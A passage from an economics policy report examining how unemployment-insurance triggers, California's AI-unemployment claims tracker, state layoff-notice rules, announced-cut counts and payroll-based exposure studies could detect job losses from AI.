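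*Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* (Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, 2019), published in the same book as Sahm's plan, proposes removing the look-back. In the paper's simulation of a recession as severe as that of 2007–2009, this adds $7.7 billion a year to a program that would otherwise cost $15.7 billion. In a mild recession it adds nothing, because unemployment does not stay high long enough.

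The look-back also matters for gradual displacement. Suppose a state's unemployment rate starts at 4.1% and rises steadily at one of the speeds used earlier to test the Sahm rule:

| Monthly rise (points) | Time to reach 6.5% | Rate at that point relative to two years earlier | Extended Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 years | 108% | Never start |
| 0.03 | 6 years 8 months | 112% | Start, then stop at about 8.3% |
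| 0.04 | 5 years | 117% | Start, then stop at about 11% |

The Sahm rule would not signal on any of these paths. A threshold based on the level of unemployment is eventually reached on the two faster ones, but only after years of job losses. On the slowest path, unemployment could pass 10% without triggering any extra weeks of benefits, because a rise of 0.48 points over two years is always too small relative to a rate above 6.5%.

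### How the triggers performed

The mandatory threshold is hard to reach because most unemployed people do not receive regular benefits. Only 28% did in 2018. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese report that the national insured rate peaked at 3.3% in the 1990–91 recession and 3.0% in the 2001 recession, well below the 5% threshold. The total rate peaked at 6.3% in the 2001 episode, so most states did not reach even the optional threshold.

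Few states had adopted that option anyway, since it would have committed them to paying half the cost. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese count no more than 11 states with the option at any one time, except in 2009–2013, when the federal government temporarily paid almost all of the cost. Congdon and Vroman (2021), in *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions*, count 12 states before the funding change and another 26, plus the District of Columbia, that adopted the option in response. They cite an estimate that these adoptions accounted for more than two thirds of the people who started receiving Extended Benefits between 2008 and 2012. Whether a state's residents got aid therefore depended on its finances as well as its unemployment rate.

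The 6.5% threshold was also slow. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022) point out in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that national unemployment did not cross it until October 2008, ten months into the recession. The Sahm rule would have triggered on the April 2008 figures. Someone laid off at the start of the recession would have run out of regular benefits after about six months, and someone already out of work would have run out sooner.

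Since 1980, the insured unemployment rate has excluded people receiving extended benefits, so it fell in late 2020 when many people moved from regular benefits to extensions, even though they still had no work. In Minnesota, the official rate dropped to 4.80%, which switched the program off while 25,302 people were collecting from it. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021), in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, calculate that the rate would have been 7.41% with those on extensions included. They found the same problem in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been receiving Extended Benefits.

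Aid can raise the total unemployment rate, because recipients have to keep looking for work and so still count as unemployed. Congdon and Vroman cite an estimate that extended benefits raised national unemployment by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in January 2011, mostly by keeping people from leaving the labor force. With unemployment at about 9%, that hardly affected the triggers. But designers of triggered programs should check whether the payments change the measure that triggers them.

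The present design would do little for new entrants and the self-employed, two groups at risk from AI. The insured rate leaves out both. New entrants count toward the total rate, but they cannot collect Extended Benefits, which require at least 20 weeks of full-time insured work or its equivalent. A hiring freeze that kept graduates out of their first jobs could therefore help trigger benefits for other people that the graduates could not collect.

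The triggers also don't account for how long people have been unemployed. In November 2026, about 1.9 million Americans had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, past the limit of regular benefits in most states. Yet according to the Congressional Research Service, as of July 2026 no state had been able to pay Extended Benefits for any week of unemployment since April 9, 2022. If AI mainly lengthens job searches, a trigger based on the share of unemployed people who have searched for more than 26 weeks would respond sooner than one based on the unemployment rate.

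### Congress's own extensions

Because the permanent program did so little, Congress repeatedly passed temporary extensions. The one it created in June 2008 was the eighth since 1958, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Unemployment Compensation (EUC08)* (2014). It offered 13 extra weeks of benefits in every state from July 6, three months before national unemployment crossed 6.5%. The benefits therefore began sooner than they would have if the legal threshold had been applied nationally, but about two months after the Sahm rule would have triggered them. The emergency programs of 1991 and 2002 started only after the recessions had ended.

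Congress amended the 2008 emergency program 11 times. At its most generous, that program and Extended Benefits together gave people in the worst-hit states 73 weeks on top of the regular 26. By then Congress had also had to fix Extended Benefits, the permanent program, with federal money and the longer look-back. Emergency benefits cost $230 billion through 2013, compared with $29.5 billion for Extended Benefits from 2008 to 2013.

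Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 because Congress did not renew them in time. Five of those lapses were in the 2008 program, and the longest ran for 49 days, from June 2 to July 22, 2010, when national unemployment was above 8%. Congress later restored the missed payments, but many people had stopped filing claims and had to apply again. States found it hard to explain that claimants should keep filing for a program that no longer existed.

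In late 2013, people in a state with very high unemployment could in principle get 67 extra weeks of benefits, 47 from the emergency program and 20 from Extended Benefits. The maximum fell to zero in January 2014, after the emergency program and the special federal funding for Extended Benefits expired at the end of December. The three-year look-back also ended in 2013.

### Simulating automatic rules

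Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested whether automatic rules would have done better. Their model generates weekly work histories for simulated people in each state from 1996 to 2019. Each week, a person is employed, on temporary layoff, otherwise unemployed and eligible for benefits, unemployed but ineligible, or out of the labor force. The chance of moving between these categories depends on the overall labor market and the person's own history, and the simulated movements add up to the official national totals.

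The researchers then applied different benefit rules to the period from 2001 to 2015. They combined three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Early trigger: a signal from the national Sahm rule adds weeks in every state for six months | No extra weeks, 26 weeks or 52 weeks |
| Tiers based on each state's unemployment rate | One tier: 26 weeks above 6.5% |
| | Three tiers: 26 weeks at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5%, 52 at 8.5% |
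| | Four tiers: the same three, plus 13 weeks at 5.5% |
| When a state drops below a threshold | Hard landing: recipients lose their remaining weeks at once |
| | Soft landing: recipients keep some or all of them |

The 18 scenarios combine three early-trigger options, three sets of tiers and two landings, and none includes a look-back. For each scenario, the researchers calculated how many weeks of long-term unemployment the benefits would have covered. They also calculated the average unemployment rate and average vacancies per unemployed person in the places and months where people collected extra benefits. They considered a rule better targeted if more of its benefits went to people in weak labor markets.

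### State signals and national signals

The national Sahm rule has signaled rises in state unemployment more reliably than separate state rules, although recessions reach some states earlier than others, which is an argument for state rules. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared each state's unemployment rate on the date of a signal with its rate six months later. After a national signal, the state rate rose by at least one percentage point in about half the cases and did not fall in any. After a signal from a state rule with the same 0.5-point threshold, the rate frequently stayed level or fell. Raising the state threshold to 1 point made this less common but did not eliminate it. The national rule missed few of the steep rises that the state rules caught.

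This is partly because state unemployment rates are hard to estimate in real time, so a signal can disappear when the figures are revised. The national household survey covers only about 1,200 households per state on average. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so before any statistical smoothing, it is about seven times larger for an average state than for the country. Having 50 separate rules also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each state's rule gave one false alarm every 25 years, there would be an average of two a year nationwide.

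Sahm has a different objection to using her rule for individual states. In an early 2024 column in Financial Advisor, she noted that the rule would have put 20 states, with more than 40% of the US labor force, in recession. She attributed much of the rise in unemployment to immigration, which had increased from an average of 900,000 people a year in the 2010s to 3.3 million in 2023. New arrivals are spread unevenly across the country. California, New Jersey and New York, the states with the highest immigrant shares, had some of the largest increases in unemployment, and their rates had since fallen from their peaks.

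Better data would reduce the errors that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found, but not those Sahm describes, where unemployment really has risen but demand for workers has not collapsed. She was right that no recession was under way. But the national rule gave a false alarm for similar reasons a few months later, so using national data doesn't remove the problem. Under the 26-week version of the early trigger, the July 2024 signal would have made extra benefits available in every state while national unemployment was 4.3%.

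That mistake would have been fairly cheap, because only people who had used up their regular benefits could have collected. Even paying a million people for 26 more weeks, at today's average of $475 a week, would have cost about $12 billion, compared with roughly $200 billion for one round of Sahm's payments to households. Longer benefits could also discourage people from taking jobs, but most of the studies that Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese review find that 13 extra weeks lengthen the average unemployment spell by only about one week.

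A third option is to count how many states are giving a signal. *A New Labor Market Stress Indicator* (Garimella, Jordà and Singh, 2025) applies the Sahm rule to every state, using benefit claims to estimate unemployment rates before official state figures begin in 1976. Since 1949, the country has been in recession every time 30 or more states met the rule at once. In July 2024, only 25 states met it. They had 47% of the labor force, compared with about 75% in past recessions. The 30-state threshold was chosen after the fact, so it may fit past recessions better than future ones, and 25 is not far below it. But the count does distinguish a nationwide downturn from one concentrated in a few places.

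Job losses concentrated in certain states may be the kind that matters for AI displacement. If the most exposed occupations cluster in those states, a national average or a count of states could hide serious losses there, while a separate trigger for each state would give frequent false alarms. False alarms become more common as the sample is divided further, for example into young workers in exposed occupations in one state. Benefit claims avoid sampling error because they are a full administrative count, but they cover only people who claim.

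### Early aid and the targeting score

Adding the Sahm rule as an early trigger never improved targeting in the simulation. Whatever the tiers and landing, the average week of extra benefits went to someone in a stronger labor market than it did without the early trigger. The Sahm rule responds to a rise in unemployment, so it can release benefits while the unemployment rate is still low.

This result follows largely from how the score works. Suppose a rule pays 300,000 people when unemployment is 9%, and an early trigger adds 100,000 people who ran out of benefits when unemployment was 5.5%. The average unemployment rate that recipients face falls from 9% to about 8.1%, so the rule looks worse targeted even though the first group has lost nothing. The score does show that early benefits would reach people with better job prospects on average, but not that those people had less need of the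 money.

A stronger argument against lengthening benefits early in a recession is that few people can use the extra weeks yet. In Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese's simulation of a severe recession, people unemployed for 27 to 46 weeks who might qualify make up only 0.8% of the labor force after one year, and the share peaks at 1.2% after two. A slightly late trigger therefore does less harm to extended benefits than to a program that pays everybody at the start of a downturn. A training program for displaced workers, by contrast, would lose much of its value if it began only after they had been out of work for six months.

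### Congress compared with the automatic rules

Congress's actual extensions covered about as much long-term unemployment as the four-tier rule with no early trigger, or the three-tier rule with 26 early weeks, and so cost about the same. But they were better targeted, concentrating benefits in weaker labor markets than any automatic rule of similar cost did.

Delay probably helped Congress's score. Unemployment often keeps rising after a recession ends, so a program that starts late, as in 2002, pays out when jobs are scarcer. The people who ran out of benefits before it started do not lower its average. The comparison also covers only two recessions, and the second probably dominates it because many more people were out of work for long periods. Congress happened to keep renewing benefits through that slump, but the study is not evidence that it would do so again.

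Chodorow-Reich and colleagues make the same point about future Congresses, one of their four reasons for still seeing value in automatic rules. The others are the repeated lapses, the sudden drop from 67 weeks to none, and predictability. People who know how long their benefits will last can better plan their spending and job search, and people still in work may feel less need to save in case they lose their jobs. In MIT News' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, Gruber emphasizes the uncertainty created when Congress extends benefits only after they have expired.

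The study found that automatic rules would cost almost no more than Congress spends anyway. But the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, has to compare them with current law, which contains no future emergency extensions. An automatic rule therefore looks like new spending, and Gruber considers this a main reason Congress has not passed one.

That argument would be much weaker for an AI trigger. Congress has extended benefits in every recession for 40 years, so it is reasonable to count future extensions as money the government will spend anyway. But Congress has no comparable record of helping workers displaced by technology while the economy is growing. An automatic program for them would be new spending on either basis, and its supporters would have to justify the full cost.

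## Unemployment claims and layoff notices: California's tracker and employers' stated reasons

The Extended Benefits triggers count unemployment claims from all occupations together. California now also sorts its claims by AI exposure. The state's Employment Development Department and the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, launched the California AI-Unemployment Tracker on June 25, 2026, according to the lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026). Its designers intend it as an early-warning system, but it has no threshold or trigger.

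### From a claim to an exposure score

People who file for unemployment benefits in California choose their last occupation from a drop-down menu. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) assigns an AI exposure score to each choice. The menu uses broad codes from an old classification, but the scores are for narrower, modern occupations, so the researchers average the scores within each code, giving more weight to occupations that employ more Californians.

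This averaging can put people in the wrong group. One code covers both statistical assistants, who score 0.89, and stock clerks, who score 0.18. The code's average is 0.53, above the 0.49 cutoff for high exposure. Stock clerks, who make up about a fifth of the workers under this code, therefore count as highly exposed when they file.

The tracker uses two kinds of score. Potential exposure measures what AI could do, scoring a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Observed exposure measures how often people use Anthropic's Claude for an occupation's tasks, so it partly reflects who Claude's customers are. The two scores have a correlation of only 0.55. Telephone operators, for example, have a potential exposure of 89.5% and an observed exposure of zero.

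For each measure, the high-exposure group is the occupations scoring in the top quarter. In 2023–2025, this group accounted for 30% of claims when measured by potential exposure and 38% when measured by observed exposure.

### The monthly figures

The lab publishes each month's figures about two weeks after the month ends and may revise them as it receives late claims. According to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), the latest update, for October 2026, shows a small fall:

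| Measure | Average monthly claims from high-exposure occupations, to September | To October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential exposure | 50,500 | 49,800 | −1.3% |
| Observed exposure | 65,800 | 64,500 | −2.0% |

These are seasonally adjusted three-month averages. The adjustment can reverse the direction of a change. In September, claims rose slightly after adjustment, but the unadjusted average fell 4.4% on the potential measure.

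Averaging also delays the signal. When a new month replaces the oldest one, the average moves by a third of the difference between them. The average's fall of 700 in October therefore means that claims were about 2,100 lower that month than in July. If monthly claims jumped by 6,000, the average would rise by only 2,000 in the first month.

The lab described October's change as "within the range of recent historical fluctuations", and it has used nearly the same words in every monthly update. It does not give the range as a number, so readers cannot tell how large a rise would count as unusual. Anyone can calculate a range from the underlying data, which are public and go back to 2017. But excluding the pandemic, as the tracker's charts do, leaves fewer than 50 months of data from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and none of those months falls in a recession. Readers can use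 them to see how much claims from exposed occupations vary in ordinary times, but not how much claims would rise in a downturn unrelated to AI.

### No statewide rise, but increases in some groups

Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from AI-exposed occupations through May 2026. Claims from the high-, moderate- and low-exposure groups moved roughly in parallel, and a newer version of the observed measure gave the same result.

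The researchers describe the high-exposure group's share of all claims as broadly stable, though it rose from 27.8% in 2017–2019 to 30.3% in 2023–2025. Claims from high-exposure occupations rose from 89 to 100 for every 100 claims from low-exposure occupations. This could mean that exposed workers had become more likely to lose their jobs, or only that more Californians worked in exposed occupations. The tracker can't distinguish the two because it doesn't divide claims by the number of people employed in each occupation.

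Claims rose more in some groups. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in high-exposure occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from similarly educated people in low-exposure occupations rose less. In the San Francisco Bay Area, high-exposure claims rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed higher than in the rest of the state. They also rose sharply in two industries with many technology workers, information and professional services. By July 2026, claims in the information industry had returned to earlier levels, according to the California Center for Population Research's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026).

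AI is a poor explanation for the peak in 2023. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants started rising several months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies were also cutting staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates were high. That October, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* noted that California's unemployment rate had risen from 3.8% to 4.6%, enough to trigger a state version of the Sahm rule. It is harder to explain without AI why claims stayed higher into 2026, though Hyman and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI was the cause.

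The researchers also tested whether the tracker picks up layoffs that employers had publicly blamed on AI. They chose six large employers that made such layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Workers at these employers had been filing about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially among people in exposed occupations, and about 58% of those affected filed within ten weeks.

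This shows that claims data record mass layoffs quickly. But a software company that laid off programmers because it had lost customers would produce the same pattern, and the test had no comparison group of layoffs with other causes. The California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) acknowledges that no existing dataset can establish that AI caused a particular job loss.

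### The problem of many subgroups

The tracker's charts divide claimants into 14 regions, 20 industries, five racial and ethnic groups, four education levels, four age bands and two genders, or 49 groups in total. Suppose an index flagged any group whose claims were higher than chance alone would produce in 95% of months. Each group would then give a false alarm in one month out of 20. If the groups varied independently, the results would be:

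| Groups monitored | Average false alarms per month | Chance of at least one | Cutoff that keeps this chance near 5% (standard deviations above normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 1.6 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 51% | 2.7 |
| 49 | 2.5 | 92% | 3.1 |

In reality the groups overlap, so false alarms would tend to fall in the same months and more months would have none. They would still average about 2.5 a month.

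A stricter cutoff prevents most of these false alarms but misses more real increases. If AI raised one group's claims by two standard deviations, the claims would exceed the 1.6 cutoff 64% of the time and the 3.1 cutoff only 14% of the time. An index's designers could avoid many of the added misses by choosing three or four groups in advance and tracking only those.

Hyman and colleagues had reasons to examine these groups. The Bay Area is the center of the AI industry, and earlier research had found effects on entry-level office workers. But they explain in their technical appendix that they put "the most striking results" in the main report, so they chose the findings partly by their outcomes. The three findings also overlap, since a software developer with a degree who lost a job in San Francisco counts in all of them.

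Random noise is still an unlikely explanation for increases that lasted more than three years. The greater risk is that a lasting slump in technology hiring affected the same groups, and a stricter cutoff wouldn't rule that out. A fairer test would be to specify these groups now and see whether their claims rise again as AI use spreads.

### People who do not appear in claims

Like the insured unemployment rate, the tracker leaves out new entrants, and many young workers who lose a job have not worked long enough to qualify for benefits. Its charts also omit people aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are too small and noisy. The tracker's finding of no disproportionate rise among younger claimants is therefore weak evidence of how AI affects young workers.

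Contractors and other self-employed people are also missing from the claims data. A freelance translator who loses clients to AI can't normally claim, even though translation is among the ten occupations with the highest potential exposure. Some eligible people don't file because they find work quickly, leave the labor force or don't know about the program. California's benefits are at most $450 a week, which replaces only about 16% of a $150,000 salary, so the best-paid workers have less reason to apply.

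Using the tracker as a trigger could also distort the data. Claimants report their own occupations, and nobody verifies the answers, according to the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market*. Claimants currently gain nothing by choosing one occupation over another, but if extra benefits depended on AI exposure, they would have a reason to choose an exposed one.

### New York's checkbox

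Layoff notices come before unemployment claims. Under New York's version of the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers with at least 50 workers must give 90 days' notice of large layoffs. In March 2025 the state added a checkbox to the form for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that check the box must name the technology.

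In about the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices in New York and none checked the box, according to the National Law Review. Nationwide, employers attributed about 4.7% of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2025 to AI. If each of the 160 New York companies had a 4.7% chance of checking the box, seven or eight would be expected to check it, and the chance that none would is less than one in a thousand. The comparison is rough, because a few large companies can account for most of the AI-attributed cuts. But the form covers any kind of automation, which makes it more surprising that no company checked the box.

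Unclear instructions may be part of the reason. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, call the checkbox mandatory. But Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted in Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, thinks employers need clearer guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer. An employer might reasonably be unsure whether a layoff counts if AI let a team do the same work with fewer people, or if the company cut staff to pay for AI equipment.

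The notices also miss smaller layoffs. A mass layoff generally requires a notice only if it affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third of the site's workforce. An employer could lay off 240 people from an office of 1,000 without filing.

Other states are adopting similar rules, and Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. California's law, SB 951, requires employers to disclose in their notices when AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff. Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027. The law leaves the size thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The state will also have to publish a quarterly summary of job losses caused by technology, which researchers could compare with the claims tracker.

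None of these notices covers hiring. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require companies with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it. U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and House members introduced a version in June 2026. Under the act, companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many layoffs were linked to AI, and the department would publish the results.

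### Counts of announced cuts

Employers are much more willing to mention AI in public announcements. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts announced job cuts by the reason employers give, and has included AI as a reason since 2023. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 total averages about 13,000 cuts a month, equal to 0.8% of all US layoffs and discharges.

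AI's share of announced cuts rose from 4.7% to 21% over the same period, but part of the increase came from a drop in total cuts. The total fell 41% from a year earlier to 692,510, partly because government cuts fell 92% (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Had the total stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12%.

The monthly figures are very volatile. The table uses the firm's *Challenger Report* (2025) for November 2025, its *Challenger Report* (2026) for May, and later figures from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary. The December figure is the difference between running totals, and the October figure comes from the summary's statement that November's count was more than 16 times October's.

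| Month | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 9% |
| December 2025 | About 140 | – |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | About 1,300 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

A threshold of 10,000 a month would have triggered a signal in May and November but not in October. Announcements also give little indication of when people will lose their jobs. CME Group (2026) warns that the count does not separate near-term cuts from later ones. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

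Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs, close to Challenger's total of about 193,000 through October 2026. The similar totals suggest that both capture most of the prominent announcements, but they can't show whether the companies gave the true cause. Neither total subtracts jobs that AI creates. Goldman also links 319,000 construction jobs to data centers, according to Lichtenberg, but few laid-off customer service workers are likely to get them.

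Even a record month of announcements would barely move California's tracker. The state accounts for about 20% of announced cuts, and that share of May's AI-attributed cuts would be roughly 7,700 jobs. If all those people lost their jobs at once and 58% filed for unemployment, there would be about 4,500 claims. Spread over three months, those claims would raise the high-exposure average by about 3%, a smaller change than September's unadjusted fall. The average was nearly flat from June to August.

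### Reasons to overstate or conceal AI's role

Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs when they speak to investors, because blaming AI makes them look efficient, while admitting to overhiring or weak sales does not. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, doubts some attributions because there is little evidence of productivity gains. That is a fair reason for caution, but companies can also cut jobs because they expect gains later.

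November's announcements are somewhat more persuasive because many came from insurers and makers of consumer products, whose layoffs can't be explained by the technology industry's overhiring. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record. But once AI becomes an accepted reason for layoffs, companies in any industry can cite it.

A company gains nothing by checking the box on a state form, and doing so could bring bad publicity, trouble with unions or attention from regulators. This could explain why AI can be a leading reason in public announcements but absent from New York's notices.

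Tying aid to employers' answers would change these incentives again. A company that had to pay a fee for each job it attributed to AI would have even more reason to leave the box blank, but if checking the box gave its workers extra benefits at public expense, the company might do so for any layoff. More specific questions would help. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast want employers' plans to name the work that AI changes, which is easier to verify than a general statement about AI.

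Layoff notices could be useful to an index even if employers never give an honest reason for the layoffs. They arrive 60 to 90 days before the job losses, while workers file unemployment claims afterwards. If the notices listed the occupations affected, a state could apply exposure scores to them and get an earlier version of the claims tracker. It would still miss small layoffs and people whom employers never hired.

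## Payroll and usage data: the Stanford, Anthropic and Yale measures

When an employer stops hiring graduates, its payroll shrinks as people leave, but it files no layoff notice and causes few unemployment claims. Three research groups look for that kind of change. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab uses payroll records. The AI company Anthropic combines a government survey with data on how people use its Claude models. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the mix of occupations across the economy. All three sort jobs by AI exposure, so their results depend partly on how they score that exposure.

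### From tasks to an exposure score

Scoring starts with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in about 800 occupations. To measure potential exposure, researchers score each task 1, 0.5 or 0 by how much a language model could speed it up, then average the scores for each occupation. California's claims tracker scores tasks the same way.

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, which the economists Massenkoff and McCrory published in March 2026, sets out the company's score of observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if Claude does the task outright and half weight if Claude assists a person. The average gives more weight to tasks that take up more of the working day. An invented office job shows how far the two scores can differ:

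| Task | Share of time | Potential score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting standard letters | 20% | 1 | 1 (automated) |
| Checking contracts | 40% | 1 | 0 (too little use) |
| Answering clients' questions | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 (assisted) |
| Meeting clients | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole job** | | **0.70** | **0.30** |

In computer and mathematical occupations, potential exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Authorizing drug refills is among the tasks with the top potential score, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude do it. Legal limits and the need for special software or human checks can keep use below what is technically possible.

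Both scores have weaknesses as the basis for an index. The potential scores reflect what language models could do in early 2023, and today's models can do far more. The observed scores change with usage, so an occupation can move into the high-exposure group without any change in employment. The observed scores agree slightly better with official job forecasts. For every 10 points of higher observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034, while potential exposure shows no such relationship.

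### Stanford's payroll gap

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranks occupations by potential exposure to AI, divides them into five groups and measures how employment has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

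Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no general displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose 10% in the other three:

Shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other occupations. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

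The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. Layoffs would have made it smaller in the highly exposed occupations. Base pay has hardly diverged either, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

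Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do the work from those where it mostly assists them. Among workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation increase in automating use was associated with employment growth 9.8 points lower. Assisting use had no significant association with growth in that age group, but was associated with growth 2.4 points higher among workers aged 41 to 49. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce that pattern. But the usage data come from 2025 and 2026, after the employment changes had begun, so some of the automation could be a response to smaller junior teams.

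The lab also updates a public dashboard monthly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes its sample as 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. From then until April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. That adds up to a shortfall of about 18% relative to the least exposed occupations, close to the study's figure. For workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

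According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, trends in particular parts of the labor market can be a leading indicator for the rest. That would be true here only if job losses among young workers spread to older ones. So far the dashboard shows only faint signs of a similar pattern, among workers up to age 34.

It is also unclear how well the payroll sample represents the country. It has too many large firms and too many exposed jobs. The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, gives a very different result for 2022 to 2024:

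| Sector | Gap for ages 22–25 in ADP data (points) | Gap in the Census survey (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The gap is growth in the most exposed occupations minus growth in the least exposed. The ADP payroll data and the Census Bureau survey agree on white-collar industries. The survey's overall gap is indistinguishable from zero, mainly because exposed young workers did well in education, health and government. Some of them may have moved there from firms that ADP covers. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, and the unweighted overall gap is −4.7 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore warn against applying their 19% figure to the whole economy.

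### Anthropic's measure and the smallest effect it can detect

Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* describes the company's project as an early-warning system for a white-collar jobs bust. Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one, while fewer openings in one occupation may be offset by more in another. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose observed exposure was zero, using the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. That survey records the last occupation of people who are out of work.

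Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the exposed group had risen very slightly relative to the other group, by an amount indistinguishable from zero. The researchers estimate that their method could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point. It should therefore detect a white-collar slump as bad as the 2007–2009 recession, which would double unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%.

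A quarter of today's labor force is about 43 million people, so the smallest detectable effect, one percentage point, is roughly 430,000 more unemployed workers. That alone would raise the national unemployment rate by 0.25 points, half the rise that triggers the Sahm rule. At Goldman's estimated drag of 11,000 jobs a month, unemployment would take more than three years to grow by 430,000, even if every lost job left one exposed worker unemployed.

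The 1-point limit also applies to an average over the whole period since November 2022. If unemployment among exposed workers jumped by 2 points in the last 10 months of a 40-month period, the average rise would be only 0.5 points. Looking at the latest months alone would reveal such a jump sooner, but the estimate would be noisier because the sample is smaller.

McCrory updated the comparison in July 2026 and again found no relative rise in unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, presents this as a rebuttal of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. The result is evidence against such a rise early in that period, but the period runs until 2030. McCrory forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year.

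The hiring results were different. Each month, about 2% of 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job in an occupation with no observed exposure, and that rate held steady, while the rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, job starts in exposed occupations were 14% lower than in 2022. That fall was only just statistically significant at the 5% level, so the true figure could be anything from almost nothing to about 28%. Workers over 25 had no such fall.

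Massenkoff and McCrory point out that the young people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the job-starts chart on March 8 because the labels of the two groups were swapped. The correction did not alter the finding, but a similar mistake in an official trigger could send aid to the wrong workers.

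### Yale's comparison with computers and the internet

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for disruption large enough to change the mix of occupations nationwide. In October 2025 it compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix had changed slightly faster this time, but that this began before ChatGPT came out. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs.

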